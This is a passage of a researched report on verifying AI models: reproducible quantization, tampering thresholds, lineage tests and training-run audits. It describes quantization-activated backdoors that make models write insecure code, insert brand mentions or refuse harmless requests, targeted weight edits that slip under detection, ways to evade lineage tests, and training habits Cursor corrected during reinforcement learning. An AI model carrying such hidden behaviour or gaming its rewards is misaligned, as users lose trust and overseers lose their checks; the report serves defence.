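| Calibration data | An importance matrix, or imatrix, which records how much each weight matters when the model reads sample text |
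| Other components | The tokenizer, the chat template and descriptive metadata |
| Build environment | The converter's version, the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings |

The format name on a download page specifies only part of how a model was quantized. "Q4_K_M", for example, stands for a mixture in which some tensors get more than 4 bits. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp's converter lists options to switch such mixtures off, leave the output layer unquantized, or apply the imatrix only to certain tensors. The converter also keeps changing, and a hosted version on Hugging Face updates from the newest llama.cpp code every six hours. Other programs write the same formats differently. *rlx gguf* uses a simpler search for the scale, so its files are valid but differ from llama.cpp's.

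### What the converter's signature proves

Suppose Heron's developer signs the full-precision weights and a hobbyist publishes a 4-bit version. The developer's OpenSSF signature lists the digests of the original files, and nobody can work out what the digest of an untampered 4-bit file should be from those digests.

The hobbyist can sign the 4-bit file too, but that signature proves only who approved it. To test a claim that the file came from Heron's signed weights, someone must repeat the conversion and compare the results, as a client of AEGIS does with the relay's code. Ordinary software can be checked this way on a large scale. In continuous tests, more than 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system rebuild to identical bytes.

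The attestation for the quantized Heron at the start of this report recorded only "converter 3.1, setting 4-bit", which is too little to repeat the conversion. One with enough detail might look like this:

```
output:        heron-claims-4bit.gguf      2cf24dba...
weights:       heron-claims-16bit.gguf     185f8db3...
recipe:        Q4_K_M, plus the format of every tensor
calibration:   heron-claims.imatrix        9f86d081...
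other parts:   tokenizer, chat template    ba7816bf...
environment:   converter release, compiler, processor type,
               arithmetic settings
signature:     Example Ltd
```

None of the signing and attestation standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires all of this. An IETF draft on model lifecycles comes closest by including a digest of the conversion tool, but a digest isn't enough to build an equivalent tool on another machine.

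### What 198 popular repositories disclose

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and dropped two that contained no GGUF weights. They read the header of one file from each of the other 198, usually the Q4_K_M version, without downloading the weights. None of the 198 passed their test, which required a repository to make the source weights and any imatrix available and to record the converter's version and build environment.

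This result partly reflects the format, since GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. The researchers therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use a standard template. No card listed the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic settings used for the conversion.

Source files were much easier to find. In 148 repositories (75%), an outsider could obtain both the weights and any calibration data. That figure is an upper bound because it includes fine-tuned models for which only the parent's weights are public, and nobody could rebuild the fine-tuned version from those. Counting only repositories that themselves contain a full-precision GGUF file lowers the total to 111 (56%).

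The score of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers disclose. Some files can still be rebuilt, because a verifier can guess the missing settings and check whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai rebuilt at least three of the 198 files without any record of the build environment, and they did not attempt most of the others.

### Rebuilding eight files

For a closer test, they chose four repositories from bartowski, who discloses the full-precision file, the imatrix and the llama.cpp release, which is more than most publishers do. They tried to rebuild a mainly 4-bit file (Q4_K_M) and an 8-bit file (Q8_0) from each repository. The table shows how many tensors matched exactly on x86 processors, common in PCs and servers, and on arm64 processors such as Apple's.

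| Model and file | Card alone, x86 | Recipe added, x86 | Recipe added and contraction off, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 | 141 of 339 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
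| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | All | All | All |

The researchers could rebuild one of the eight files from the information on the card. With two undisclosed settings as well, they could rebuild seven on x86 and five on arm64.

One of these settings is the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had given some tensors more bits than llama.cpp's standard mixture does. The card omits this, but the published file's header lists each tensor's format, so a verifier can copy the recipe from there. When the researchers did this for the smallest model, all 23 versions matched, although none had matched from the card alone.

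The second setting is floating-point contraction, which lets a processor calculate a × b + c with one rounding at the end instead of rounding after both the multiplication and the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.00880 with one rounding and 0.01 with two, because the product, 5.6088, is first rounded to 5.61. When two scales are almost equally good, such a difference can change which one the converter chooses, and therefore some of the block's codes. The standard build of the llama.cpp release behind the Qwen3.5 files contracts on arm64 but not on x86, so on x86 only the recipe was missing.

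The remaining mismatches had other causes. On arm64, two 8-bit files differed in a single tensor because the processors write different codes for all-zero blocks. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts its conversion code to the machine it is built on. The researchers tried six builds, and none reproduced the publisher's file.

In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of contraction, the researchers converted one model to four formats on both types of processor, ten times each. On any one machine, the same build always produced the same file. Between machines, the standard builds produced different files in three of the four formats. When the researchers turned contraction off, the files matched in all four formats.

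Turning contraction off barely reduced quality in the one model and format the researchers tested. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is too small to distinguish from zero. A July 2026 proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September.

A verifier also needs the publisher's own imatrix. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but converting the model with the recomputed imatrix changed 141 of its 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the imatrix itself and include its digest in the attestation.

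### Why small differences give tampering room to hide

If legitimate rebuilds differ slightly, a verifier might accept any file that is close enough. An attacker could then hide changes within the allowed difference.

Liu and Tsai measured how much room this leaves for tampering in a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Contraction alone changed 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit file, typically by about 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. An attacker who moves a code up or down by one step typically changes the weight by about 27% of that standard deviation. They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 10% of the standard deviation and looked for the detection floor, the smallest amount of tampering that this count reliably reveals.

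If the verifier knows which two build environments to compare, it can detect one-step changes at random positions once they affect 0.02% of the weights. If it has to allow for all five pairs of environments in the calibration, that threshold rises to about 0.2%, and an attacker could change about 2 million weights unnoticed.

An attacker who chooses which positions to change can do more with fewer changes. In one test, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", using edits too small for any of their statistics to detect. Two of their three attempts at such edits worked. An exact comparison would have detected all of these edits.

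Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding. The converter would sign a full list of inputs, and independent volunteers or organisations would repeat the conversion and publish each match or mismatch in a transparency log. Ordinary users could then look up the result without converting anything themselves.

### Checking a random sample

Rebuilding only part of a file would be cheaper. Suppose that a file has N units, such as groups of 256 weights, and that an attacker has altered m of them. The verifier picks k units at random and rebuilds each one. The chance that the first pick misses every altered unit is (N − m)/N. After a miss, one fewer unaltered unit remains, so the chance of missing again is slightly lower, and the chance of missing every time is:

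```
P(miss) = (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × ... × (N − m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)
        ≤ (1 − m/N)^k
        ≤ e^(−km/N)
```

The second line holds because no factor is larger than the first. The chance of catching the attacker is therefore at least 1 − e^(−km/N). For a 95% chance, the verifier sets e^(−km/N) to 0.05, which gives k = ln(20) × N/m, or about 3N/m. If 1,000 units in 1,000,000 are altered, about 3,000 checks are enough.

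The number of checks grows quickly when the attacker alters fewer units:

| Altered units in 1,000,000 | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 100 | About 29,500 |
| 10 | About 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

A random sample is therefore weakest against a small, targeted change. The method also works only if the conversion is reproducible and the converter commits to the file before learning which units the verifier will pick. The verifier needs the matching source weights to rebuild even one unit. If the developer signed a single digest of the whole source file, the verifier has to download all of it to confirm that those weights are genuine. Once the verifier has the whole file, converting all of it again is usually the better option.

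### Honest conversions that misbehave

A file can match an exact rebuild and still be harmful, because the original weights may have been prepared to misbehave only after quantization. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, demonstrated this with GGUF files. They prepared separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of bad behaviour and tested each before and after an ordinary Q4_K_M conversion:

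| Behaviour | Original model | Prepared model, full precision | Prepared model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the model prepared to write insecure code once quantized looked safer than the original. After conversion, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 65.7% to 64.6%, so general benchmarks showed little sign of the problem either. When the researchers prepared weights to produce the unwanted behavior in nine GGUF formats at once, the largest gaps between full precision and a quantized version were 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for the brand name and 30.1 for refusals.

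This is possible because many different full-precision models convert to the same quantized file. In the earlier example, every weight between 0.275 and 0.325 gets the code 6 at a scale of 0.05. Dardini and colleagues conclude that testing the original weights cannot certify the quantized model. Their examples include translation models that never confused friend with enemy in tests at full precision, but swapped the two in up to 85% of cases after quantization. The test messages were synthetic, so the rate may differ for real ones.

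Neither signatures nor rebuilding can detect this attack, because the developer signed the weights and the converter converted them correctly. However, the attack may not be easy to carry out. In a preliminary attempt, Liu and Tsai ran the public *Mind the Gap* code on a model with 0.5 billion weights and did not produce a working attack.

Checking the file on disk may not help either, because some servers quantize a model as they load it. In a case study in *AGENTQ* (2026), two servers loaded byte-identical weights. The model behaved normally on the server that ran it at 16 bits and misbehaved on the one that quantized it to 4 bits. A hardware attestation would therefore have to cover the server's quantization setting as well as the weights' digest.

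Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion can restore the original model's level of code security. But the right amount differs between models, and too much makes the model worse. Adding noise also prevents anyone else from rebuilding the file unless the converter publishes the noise. Researchers were still working on defences in November 2026, when *ReQOR* proposed a repair method for defenders who don't know whether a model is compromised or what it might do.

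The most direct precaution is to test the quantized model itself, with the settings it will run with. Such tests can miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but they also catch honest mistakes. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 GGUF files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most 6 of 164 programming problems. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so those files were not corrupted.

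Four of the five were versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and whoever converted them had not used an imatrix. When Patodiya added one, three of the four went from solving no problems to solving between 76 and 113. An earlier version of the study wrongly called the files defective because it compared them with another distributor's files, which did use an imatrix. Patodiya's screening test takes about 30 seconds per file, but Ollama's library still offered the five broken files in October 2026, two months after the first test.

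## Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: establishing which model another was built from

Anyone with the right inputs can check a quantization by repeating it and comparing the result with the published file. Hardly anybody can do this for a large training run, so when one company trains another company's model further, outsiders need other evidence of where the new model came from. In March 2026, the origin of Composer 2, a programming model from the AI coding tool maker Cursor, became a public question.

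### How the base model became known

According to VentureBeat, Cursor's launch post credited Composer 2's quality to the company's first continued pretraining run. Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of text, so the phrase implied that Composer 2 had a parent model, but the post didn't name it.

VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn found the name within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program on the developer's computer that displays each request as it passes. The model name in one request was "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

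Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, estimating that a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, which said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base, and Cursor named it again when launching the next version, Composer 2.5.

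The identifier was a good lead, because Cursor had no obvious reason to put another company's model name in its own traffic. But it was only a label, and Cursor could have renamed the model, as Fynn pointed out ("At least rename the model ID"), or kept the old name for a different model.

A gateway on the same route could have logged the identifier, but its operator could not have relied on finding it. Cursor had already blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and soon did the same for Composer 2. Even if Fynn had found no identifier, its absence would not have shown that Cursor trained the model from scratch. The companies' own statements settled which model Cursor had built Composer 2 from. Outsiders could not check the weights, because Cursor offers Composer 2 only inside its own product.

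### What related weights have in common

Training normally starts from random numbers, so two developers who start separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they use the same design and data. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble its parent's.

Cosine similarity is a simple measure of this resemblance. For two lists of weights, a and b, it is:

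```
cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)
```

In the earlier quantization example, the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.26 became 0.30, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.24. The cosine between these two lists is 0.9995. The cosine between the original weights and an unrelated list, such as 0.12, 0.25, −0.30 and −0.05, is about −0.005. Two unrelated lists of four numbers could match by chance, but lists of millions practically never do. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and its full-precision parent, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

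### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is an open-source tool that compares two models, or searches for one model's relatives among about 150 base models. It first reads each model's configuration file, which describes the architecture. If the architectures match closely enough, the tool reports a confirmed match and the weights play no part in the verdict. Otherwise it combines five signals from the weights into a score between 0 and 1:

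| Signal | What the tool compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How selected tokens relate to one another in the model's embeddings (the list of numbers that represents each token) |
| Embedding norm distribution | The spread of the embeddings' sizes, which reflects how often words appeared in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The small layers that keep values in range, which fine-tuning barely changes |
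| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights rises and falls from layer to layer |
| Weight-value cosine | Weights, or statistical summaries of them, in corresponding layers |

The tool also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because many unrelated models share one.

Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that 96.4% of the verdicts were correct, 98.1% of the reported matches were real, and the tool found 94.6% of the real relationships. These percentages imply three missed relationships and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes could explain the misses but not the false match, because the models in that pair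 were unrelated.

The accuracy is probably somewhat lower on new models. Cisco's documentation says the developers used a 111-pair benchmark to set each signal's weight, and these appear to be the same pairs used to measure the accuracy.

The architecture check is a more serious weakness. Cisco points out that a configuration file cannot show whether somebody copied the weights or trained them independently. A developer could copy an open model's configuration, train weights from scratch and still get a confirmed match. The tool did correctly distinguish Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent imitation, but evidence of descent comes from the separate score for the weights.

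### A statistical test of independence

A similarity score does not show how likely unrelated models are to score as high by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates that probability exactly under certain assumptions. Its null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights.

The test uses the fact that the hidden units inside a layer have no natural order. If somebody shuffles the units and moves their connections with them, the model gives exactly the same answers. Standard training also treats every position alike, so a shuffled version of A was as likely to arise as A itself. The permutation test works as follows:

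1. Measure how similar A's weights are to B's.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again.
3. Repeat this many times and count how many shuffled copies are at least as similar to B as the original A.

Leaving aside a rule for ties, the p-value is:

```
p = (1 + shuffled copies at least as similar) / (1 + all shuffled copies)
```

If A and B are independent, A's original order has no special relation to B's, and p is equally likely to take any of its possible values. If B descends from A, the tenth unit in B still resembles the tenth unit in A, and shuffling A's units destroys that resemblance. If none of 99 shuffled versions is as similar to B as the original A, p is 0.01.

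Smaller p-values would need many more shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster test. They pair each unit in A with one in B so that the overall similarity is as high as possible, then check whether the paired units are in the same order in A and B. Five independent units would fall in perfect order by chance 1 time in 120. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partly preserved order can be overwhelming evidence.

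The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. These results don't show that the tests would work on Composer 2, because Robinson's estimate implies that Cursor used about three times as much computing power as the base model had needed.

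The permutation test's p-value depends on assumptions about only one of the two models, so a developer who knows how their own model was trained can test a suspected copy without trusting whoever released it. But the copier can avoid detection by shuffling the hidden units before release, without reducing the model's quality.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also offer an alignment test, which matches units, whatever their order, by how they respond to the same inputs before comparing the models. It still found related models after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch. Its result is no longer an exact p-value, although it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs.

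### Which changes the tests survive

The model another was built from is easiest to identify after fine-tuning. It is harder to identify after merging, which combines the weights of several models; pruning, which removes weights or whole layers; or distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs.

| Change | Cisco's kit | Zhu and colleagues | Bin Adil and Aamir |
|---|---|---|---|
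| Fine-tuning | Found every ordinary case in its benchmark | Found every case tested | Found every parent in its benchmark |
| Merging | Found small add-ons (LoRA adapters) merged into a model | Alignment test can find copied layers | Can estimate each parent's share |
| Pruning | Leaves out signals it cannot compute | Alignment test found the source layers of a pruned model | No reliable verdict if the number of layers changes |
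| Distillation | Can miss extreme cases | Counts the student as independent | Cannot detect it |

Removing individual weights leaves more evidence of a model's origin than removing layers does. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a different weight-based method gave GPT-2 models an average score of 0.937 out of 1 after 30% to 70% of their weights were pruned, compared with 0.980 after light fine-tuning. The experiment covered only nine pruned models and three fine-tuned ones.

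Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate the recipe of a merged model because most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights. For example, if a weight is 0.20 in the shared base model, 0.30 in one fine-tuned parent, 0.10 in the other and 0.24 in the merged model, the recipe could be 70% of the first parent and 30% of the second. Many recipes could produce that one value, but usually only one fits about 500,000 sampled weights well. In one test, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the published ones. The method can't reliably estimate each parent's share when the parents are too alike, but the tool warns the user in those cases.

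Whether a distilled model counts as derived from its teacher depends partly on the definition. Zhu and colleagues call the student independent because it can start from its own random weights, while Cisco's published standard for defining "provenance" counts it as a descendant. Two auditors could therefore agree on how a company trained a model but disagree about whether it was derived from another model.

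### What a match leaves open

A match in Zhu and colleagues' tests could mean that model B descends from model A, that A descends from B, or that both descend from a third model. An investigator needs release dates, training records or an admission to tell these cases apart.

The Composer 2 case was easy to resolve because Cursor confirmed that the model was built from Kimi K2.5. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied it. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compares the pattern across layers between models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the two models' patterns had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated pairs usually fall between about 0.3 and 0.7. The gap is suspicious, but that range doesn't show how often the method would wrongly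 link unrelated models. Cisco's standard treats two models as independent when the evidence is unclear, because a mistaken accusation can do immediate harm.

### Why ancestry matters

A base model's licence may place conditions on anything built from the model. VentureBeat suggests that Composer 2's launch may not have met the attribution requirements in Kimi's licence, though Moonshot did not complain of this in its statement. A customer who doesn't know about the base model cannot check whether the supplier has met the licence conditions.

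Flaws can also pass from a parent model to its descendants. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, cite experiments in which planted backdoors survived later training. If somebody found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, every company using a descendant would want to test for it. An inventory sorted by publisher would list Composer 2 under Cursor, so a company relying on that inventory might never test Composer 2 for the backdoor.

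However, a company that knows a model's ancestry still has to test the model itself, because ancestry only shows where a flaw could have come from. Later training can remove a parent's behaviour or add something new. During reinforcement learning, Cursor noticed that Composer 2 had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only its terminal tool, and adjusted the rewards to deal with such habits. A lineage test could have given much the same result before and after that correction. Traits can also pass between models through training data, without any shared weights for these tests to find.

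### Checking a declared parent against the weights

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a survey in which more than 60% of models documented no parent. A signed attestation would be more useful because it would tie the insurance assistant to the exact Heron release it was built from. It could also list a distillation teacher, which a comparison of weights may miss. But the signer could lie or leave a parent out.

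A parent inferred from the weights doesn't depend on the signer's honesty, but the answer is less exact. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may be unable to decide between two closely related versions of Mistral, for example, and a search can only find parents in its database. Inference therefore works better as a check on a declared parent than as a replacement for it:

| Signed claim | Result from the weights | What follows |
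|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from Heron | Matches Heron | The claim is plausible |
| Fine-tuned from Heron | No match | The claim may be false, or the later changes too large for the test |
| Trained from scratch | Matches Heron | The claim needs an explanation |
| Trained from scratch | No match | No contradiction, but an unlisted parent or a teacher remains possible |

The checker must first confirm that the tested files have the digests in the claim.

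NVIDIA documents which of its Nemotron models it built on Qwen weights, which on Meta's Llama and which on its own. Chang and colleagues compared these declarations with inferred ancestry. They looked for each Nemotron model's 15 closest relatives in a catalogue of 184 models, using only the weight score from Cisco's kit and not the architecture shortcut. Qwen models made up 12% of the catalogue.

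| Declared base | Nemotron models | Average share of Qwen among the closest 15 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 7–33% |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% | 7–33% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 0% |

The averages fall in the order expected from NVIDIA's declarations, and an order this clear would appear in about one in 100,000 random rearrangements of the labels. A separate method based on the models' outputs gave the same order. But these results support the declarations only as a group. The ranges for Qwen-based models and NVIDIA's own are identical, so a model with a share of 20% could be either kind. To check the declaration for a particular model, an auditor should compare that model directly with its named parent.

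For Composer 2, that auditor would need access to Cursor's private weights. Cursor could allow the comparison on its own machines and let the auditor sign the result together with the weights' digest. Customers could then rely on the auditor rather than Cursor for the model's ancestry, but they would still need separate evidence that Cursor's servers were running those weights.

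## Training records: proving how a model was trained

An auditor with access to Composer 2's weights could check that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5. The auditor could learn much less from them about the data and settings Cursor used afterwards. Outsiders have to learn those from records the developer makes during training, and need some way to check that the records are true.

### What a training attestation can state

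Suppose that the company behind the insurance assistant pays a cloud provider to fine-tune Heron. The provider's attestation might look like this in simplified form, with stand-in digests:

```
output:        heron-claims.safetensors             185f8db3...
start:         heron.safetensors                    5e884898...
data:          claims-examples, November 2025       9f86d081...
               every document used twice
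code:          training script and configuration    ba7816bf...
environment:   container image, library versions    e3b0c442...
settings:      learning rate, batch size, seed      6b86b273...
hardware:      accelerator type, driver version     d4735e3a...
run:           start and end times, training log    4e074085...
signature:     the provider's training service
```

The six entries from "data" to "run" follow a list that Tan and colleagues propose. The data entry includes how the run sampled the documents, because a dataset's digest doesn't show whether the model saw every document once or a tenth of them many times. The "start" line is an addition, because the list has no separate item for the weights a run starts from, and a fine-tuned model gets most of its abilities from those weights.

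Tan and colleagues propose recording only a digest of some details, such as random seeds and driver versions. The digest prevents the provider from changing its account later. But the client can't read the seed from the digest, so the provider has to disclose the seed before the client can check it against the record.

### The admission gate

Tan and colleagues' admission gate uses these records when a model, dataset or software package is about to enter a company's systems. It does four things:

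1. It refuses unsafe file formats such as pickle.
2. It verifies the signatures and attestations, if there are any.
3. It scans the files and packages for malicious code.
4. It takes account of warnings from the company's security monitoring, if the company has any.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines it and lists possible fixes, such as a safer format or a signed record of its origin. If the team loads the model in an isolated test environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the model.

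An admission gate checks a file before anyone uses it and, unlike the gateways described earlier, does not process prompts. A company that uses a model through a provider has no file to check, so only the provider could run such a gate.

Tan and colleagues have not yet evaluated the gate, but they plan to measure how many steps of known attacks trigger at least one of its rules. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless files, which matters just as much because a gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

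### Why a signed record may be false

Suppose that the provider skips half the training to save computing time and signs the attestation above anyway. The gate would accept it, because the signature is valid and the digest matches the file. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a study of outsourced fine-tuning, point out that a finished model and a plausible loss curve do not establish that the provider followed the agreed procedure. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training data, and normally falls during training.)

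There are three ways to get better evidence than the provider's word. Protected hardware can make the record, somebody can repeat part of the training, or the provider can supply a mathematical proof. How much each of them establishes depends on which of these statements about the data a client wants to verify:

- This data was used.
- No other data was used.
- The data was good.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a 2023 proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, shows why the first two statements differ. It describes a developer who trains a model on privately scraped text and then trains it further on the trust's data. The developer used the trust's data, but also used other data. The third statement is a judgement about the data's content, and it can be false even when the first two are true.

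### Records made by protected hardware

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, present a system from Intel that records training as it happens:

1. A program that runs beside the training job computes a digest of every input file, and checks each one against an expected value and its own earlier records.
2. The training code runs inside a trusted execution environment, which measures the software it has loaded.
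3. The program tracks changes to the weights and settings during the run.
4. At the end, it signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the measured software with a key created inside the protected area.
5. The record includes the digests of the inputs' own records, so a verifier can follow the chain back to the original data. It then goes into a transparency log.

In an ordinary training service, an administrator could edit the script or the log before the service signs the record. With Atlas, a changed script would produce a different measurement, and the administrator couldn't access the signing key. As with AEGIS, the client still has to know what the measured code does, since a training script might download extra text while it runs.

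Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests on BERT, a small language model, and on a search-ranking model built on base models of about 2 billion weights. Its main weakness is with large models, which train on many GPUs at once. Spoczynski and colleagues describe GPU attestation as a remaining difficulty and leave the coordination of several protected machines to future work. For a large model, Atlas would therefore leave most of the computation outside the protected area. The paper also argues that the system is secure but reports no attempts to attack it.

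Data can also change between the disk and the GPU. Checking it there is awkward because training jobs shuffle their data, so one batch may mix examples from several suppliers. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, therefore attaches a digest to each example. One of its methods combines digests by addition, so the GPU can process them in any order. Sentry checked datasets up to 180 times as fast as a CPU version.

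### Re-running part of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) is an early proposal for checking training without special hardware. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

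Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats a random sample. By the sampling formula used earlier for quantized files, a verifier who re-runs 20 of 1,000 segments has at least a 64% chance of catching a developer who falsified 50. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 2%.

A dishonest developer may need to tamper with only one segment. If the developer adds undisclosed data to that segment and then trains honestly, every later segment will reproduce correctly, because the verifier starts each one from a checkpoint that already contains the change.

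A dishonest developer could also try to invent a training history that reproduces the final weights. They could claim that training started from "random" weights that were already close to the final ones, or design training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the random seed from the digests of all the training examples. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document changes both. A developer therefore can't practically finish a model and then search for an innocuous dataset that would have produced it.

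The researchers also found a cheap test that covers every segment. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. The verifier measures this as follows:

```
memorisation = average loss on text held out of training
               − loss on the claimed training text
```

If the developer trained on the listed data, the model's memorisation of each segment's text should jump at the checkpoint after that segment. The verifier can check this with 1% of the data. Together, the new tests require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, excluding any segments the verifier re-runs.

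Choi and colleagues tried these methods on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps, and tested the memorisation effect on public models with up to 1 billion weights. They simulated a developer who joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another to hide the second run's data. The weights changed abruptly at the join. When the researchers added invented checkpoints to smooth the change, the memorisation test detected them, because training on the listed data had not produced them.

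Undisclosed additions are harder to detect. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more of a different kind, the memorisation test didn't detect it, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it confirmed the addition. But a modest amount of data added to a few segments would go undetected, so they say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which Cursor used for Composer 2, because the developer doesn't know all the data in advance.

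### Why honest runs differ

Re-running the training rarely gives exactly the same weights unless the developer has prepared for it, because of the rounding differences described earlier. If a computer rounds to three significant digits after each addition, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 when it adds from left to right, but 1.01 when it adds the two small numbers first. GPUs split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the rounded results of the one before, so small differences can grow.

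The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues use a measure from earlier research that compares the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the segment:

```
error = distance(re-run, reported)
        / average of distance(re-run, start)
                 and distance(reported, start)
```

For example, if the weights moved about 5 in both runs and the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 0.02. To choose a tolerance, the verifier repeats an honest segment several times and measures how much the results vary. A very tight tolerance would cause honest developers to be accused, while a loose one would leave room to hide changes, as with quantized files that only roughly match.

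Deterministic training removes the need for a tolerance. The developer uses software that performs every calculation in a fixed order, so the verifier can compare digests and treat any difference as a failure. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each checkpoint must record the complete training state, including the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data, because the weights alone are not enough to continue the same run.

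The verifier's hardware also has to round the same way as the developer's. Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 system called Hawkeye that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's GPUs on an ordinary processor. If such methods become practical for whole training steps, the verifier won't need the same GPUs as the developer.

### Auditing a cloud provider's training run

Xia and colleagues' system, ReplayAudit, shows how a client might check the provider in the Heron example:

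1. The client and provider agree on the data, the settings and the starting weights.
2. The provider records a digest for every training step, along with the loss and the size of the change to the weights. It also saves full checkpoints at intervals.
3. When training ends, the provider seals the records so that it can't edit them unnoticed.
4. A random draw then selects the steps to check.
5. The auditor loads the last checkpoint before each selected step, retrains up to that step and compares the results.

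The draw has to come after the seal, or the provider could compute only the selected steps honestly.

If the auditor checks 10 of 200 training steps at random, it has a 5% chance of selecting a single altered step and a 41% chance of selecting at least one of ten. To try to raise these odds, ReplayAudit checks steps with unusual reported values more often. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the steps classed as unusual included 9 of 15 with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where the provider had skipped the update.

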